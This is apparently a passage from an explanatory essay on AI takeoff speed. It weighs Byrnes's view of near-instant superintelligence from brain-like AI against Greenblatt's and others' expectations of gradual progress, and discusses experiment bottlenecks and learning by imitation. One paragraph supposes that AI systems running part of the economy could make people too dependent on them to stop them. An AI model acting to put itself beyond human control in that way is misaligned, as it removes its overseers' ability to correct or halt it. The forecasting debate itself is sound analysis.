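A commenter on Pope's essay gives an example of how waiting for results can limit a capable AI. In the example, a human researcher takes a week to design an experiment with a 50 percent chance of success, and an AI takes an hour to design one with a 75 percent chance. Both then wait three weeks for the result. The AI has 0.75 successes every 21 days and the human has 0.5 every 28 days, so the AI is only twice as productive, although it designs experiments far faster. The example assumes that each runs one experiment at a time. An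 AI with enough laboratories could run hundreds at once, but someone would have to build those laboratories first.

*Limits to Learning* supports its general claim with the scaling laws of language models, such as the formula fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues. In that formula, even unlimited model size cannot make up for a severe shortage of data, but the formula describes only one type of learner. A person who has encountered 210 million words can do things that models needed trillions of words to learn, so a given amount of data does not limit every algorithm to the same ability. A more convincing argument is that some facts about the world are not in the existing record in any form, and no amount of thought will reveal them.

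Nobody knows how much a better reader could find in existing work. Byrnes thinks a great deal. He writes that in his own brain research, the data he needs often already exist among hundreds of thousands of published but poorly analysed papers. He calls experiments the fuel of research, and discernment its engine and steering wheel. Some scientists have always made much more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they knew what to measure and what the results meant.

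DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, supports both sides. It learned from about 170,000 known structures and went on to predict some 200 million, far more than laboratories could have measured. But scientists had spent decades measuring the structures it learned from. The best evidence against *Limits to Learning* would be a string of major discoveries that AI made in experimental fields without new experiments. If AI systems instead read everything and then advanced only as fast as new laboratory results came in, that would be evidence against Byrnes's view.

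Both sides agree that many AI systems together could get far beyond their culture, though *Limits to Learning* denies that any single AI could. According to the paper, if AI systems ran part of the economy, they could gain experience there and develop a culture of their own, and people might come to depend on them too much to stop them. Byrnes expects collaborating AI systems to build on one another's ideas as scientists do, and to go as far beyond present knowledge as we have gone beyond ancient Egypt. They would also think faster than people and could copy themselves.

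So the remaining disagreement is mainly about speed, which depends on how many steps have to wait for the outside world. Running a million copies of one AI may help less than one would expect, because progress in a collective brain comes partly from people trying different things, and the copies might all try the same thing.

### Would imitation make the jump smaller?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and the critic who suggested mixing imitation of human data into a brain-like algorithm, expects gradual progress for another reason. He thinks developers will have a weaker version of any new method before they have a complete one. They will make the weak version useful by combining it with language models or training it partly on human examples, then sell it and improve it. People would therefore have warning before the complete version arrived. He expects that more than a year before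 anyone can train a superintelligent AI on a gaming chip, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

Byrnes expects almost no warning before superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that getting there will take between zero and 30 person-years of research once a brain-like AI first does anything impressive. He contrasts this with the forecast *AI 2027*, which puts the work at millions of person-years. His guess is so low mainly because he thinks the core of intelligence is fairly simple.

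Greenblatt answers that a simple idea can still take a long time to get right. He says one could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, but working it out took years of research. Another commenter argues that evolution builds things in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm may consist of perhaps twenty separate inventions that engineers will have to find one by one. Somebody else replies that engineers may not find them in a useful order, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until you add the last piece.

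Byrnes also doubts that imitation would help. A language model that has seen people give a certain answer in a certain situation tends to give it too, whether or not it makes sense. He imagines a person, Alice, with an extra part in her brain that makes her repeat whatever she has heard others say in the same situation, and he thinks this part would get in the way of her understanding. He does think Alice would benefit from predicting what her friend Bob would say, because she could then consult an imaginary Bob and ignore him when he was wrong. A brain-like AI could learn to predict people in this way without copying them.

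Greenblatt does not think the distinction between imitation and prediction matters much. He argues that in either case people learn from data about other people, and that such data should help an AI pass through the human range of ability more smoothly. He adds that language models do more than repeat what they have seen, since training on more or less random programs that people have put online makes them better at all kinds of tasks.

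The game-playing programs support Greenblatt more than Byrnes on this point. AlphaStar began by imitating people and kept improving with practice, and AlphaGo Zero's lead over programs that had used human games may have had other causes. So there is little sign that early imitation does lasting harm. But a bad habit in a game soon leads to defeats, so practice can correct it. The opinions Alice repeats might survive for years, because nothing as clear as a defeat would show her that they were wrong.

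A combined system that worked well early and improved steadily would be strong evidence against Byrnes. Greenblatt would have been wrong if developers tried many combinations, none did better than an ordinary language model, and a brain-like learner trained without imitation then overtook them all.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) also expects a smooth change, but because of how AI companies behave. He thinks they will not risk a new method while language models keep improving. When the improvement stops, they will try existing proposals, and progress will continue where language models left off at about the same rate. But he also notes that most of the five years between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have enough computers to train a new kind of system at full size almost at once.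 That would remove one of the delays that made earlier progress gradual. David Silver's company is also not waiting for language models to stop improving before trying to do without human data.

Learning from people could also slow a new system down after a fast start. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that systems that imitate people tend to stop improving at about human level, and suggests that anything that learns from people as people do may also tend to stop there, for some of the same reasons. Such an AI might catch up with human experts in months and then improve much more slowly, because it would have nobody left to learn from.
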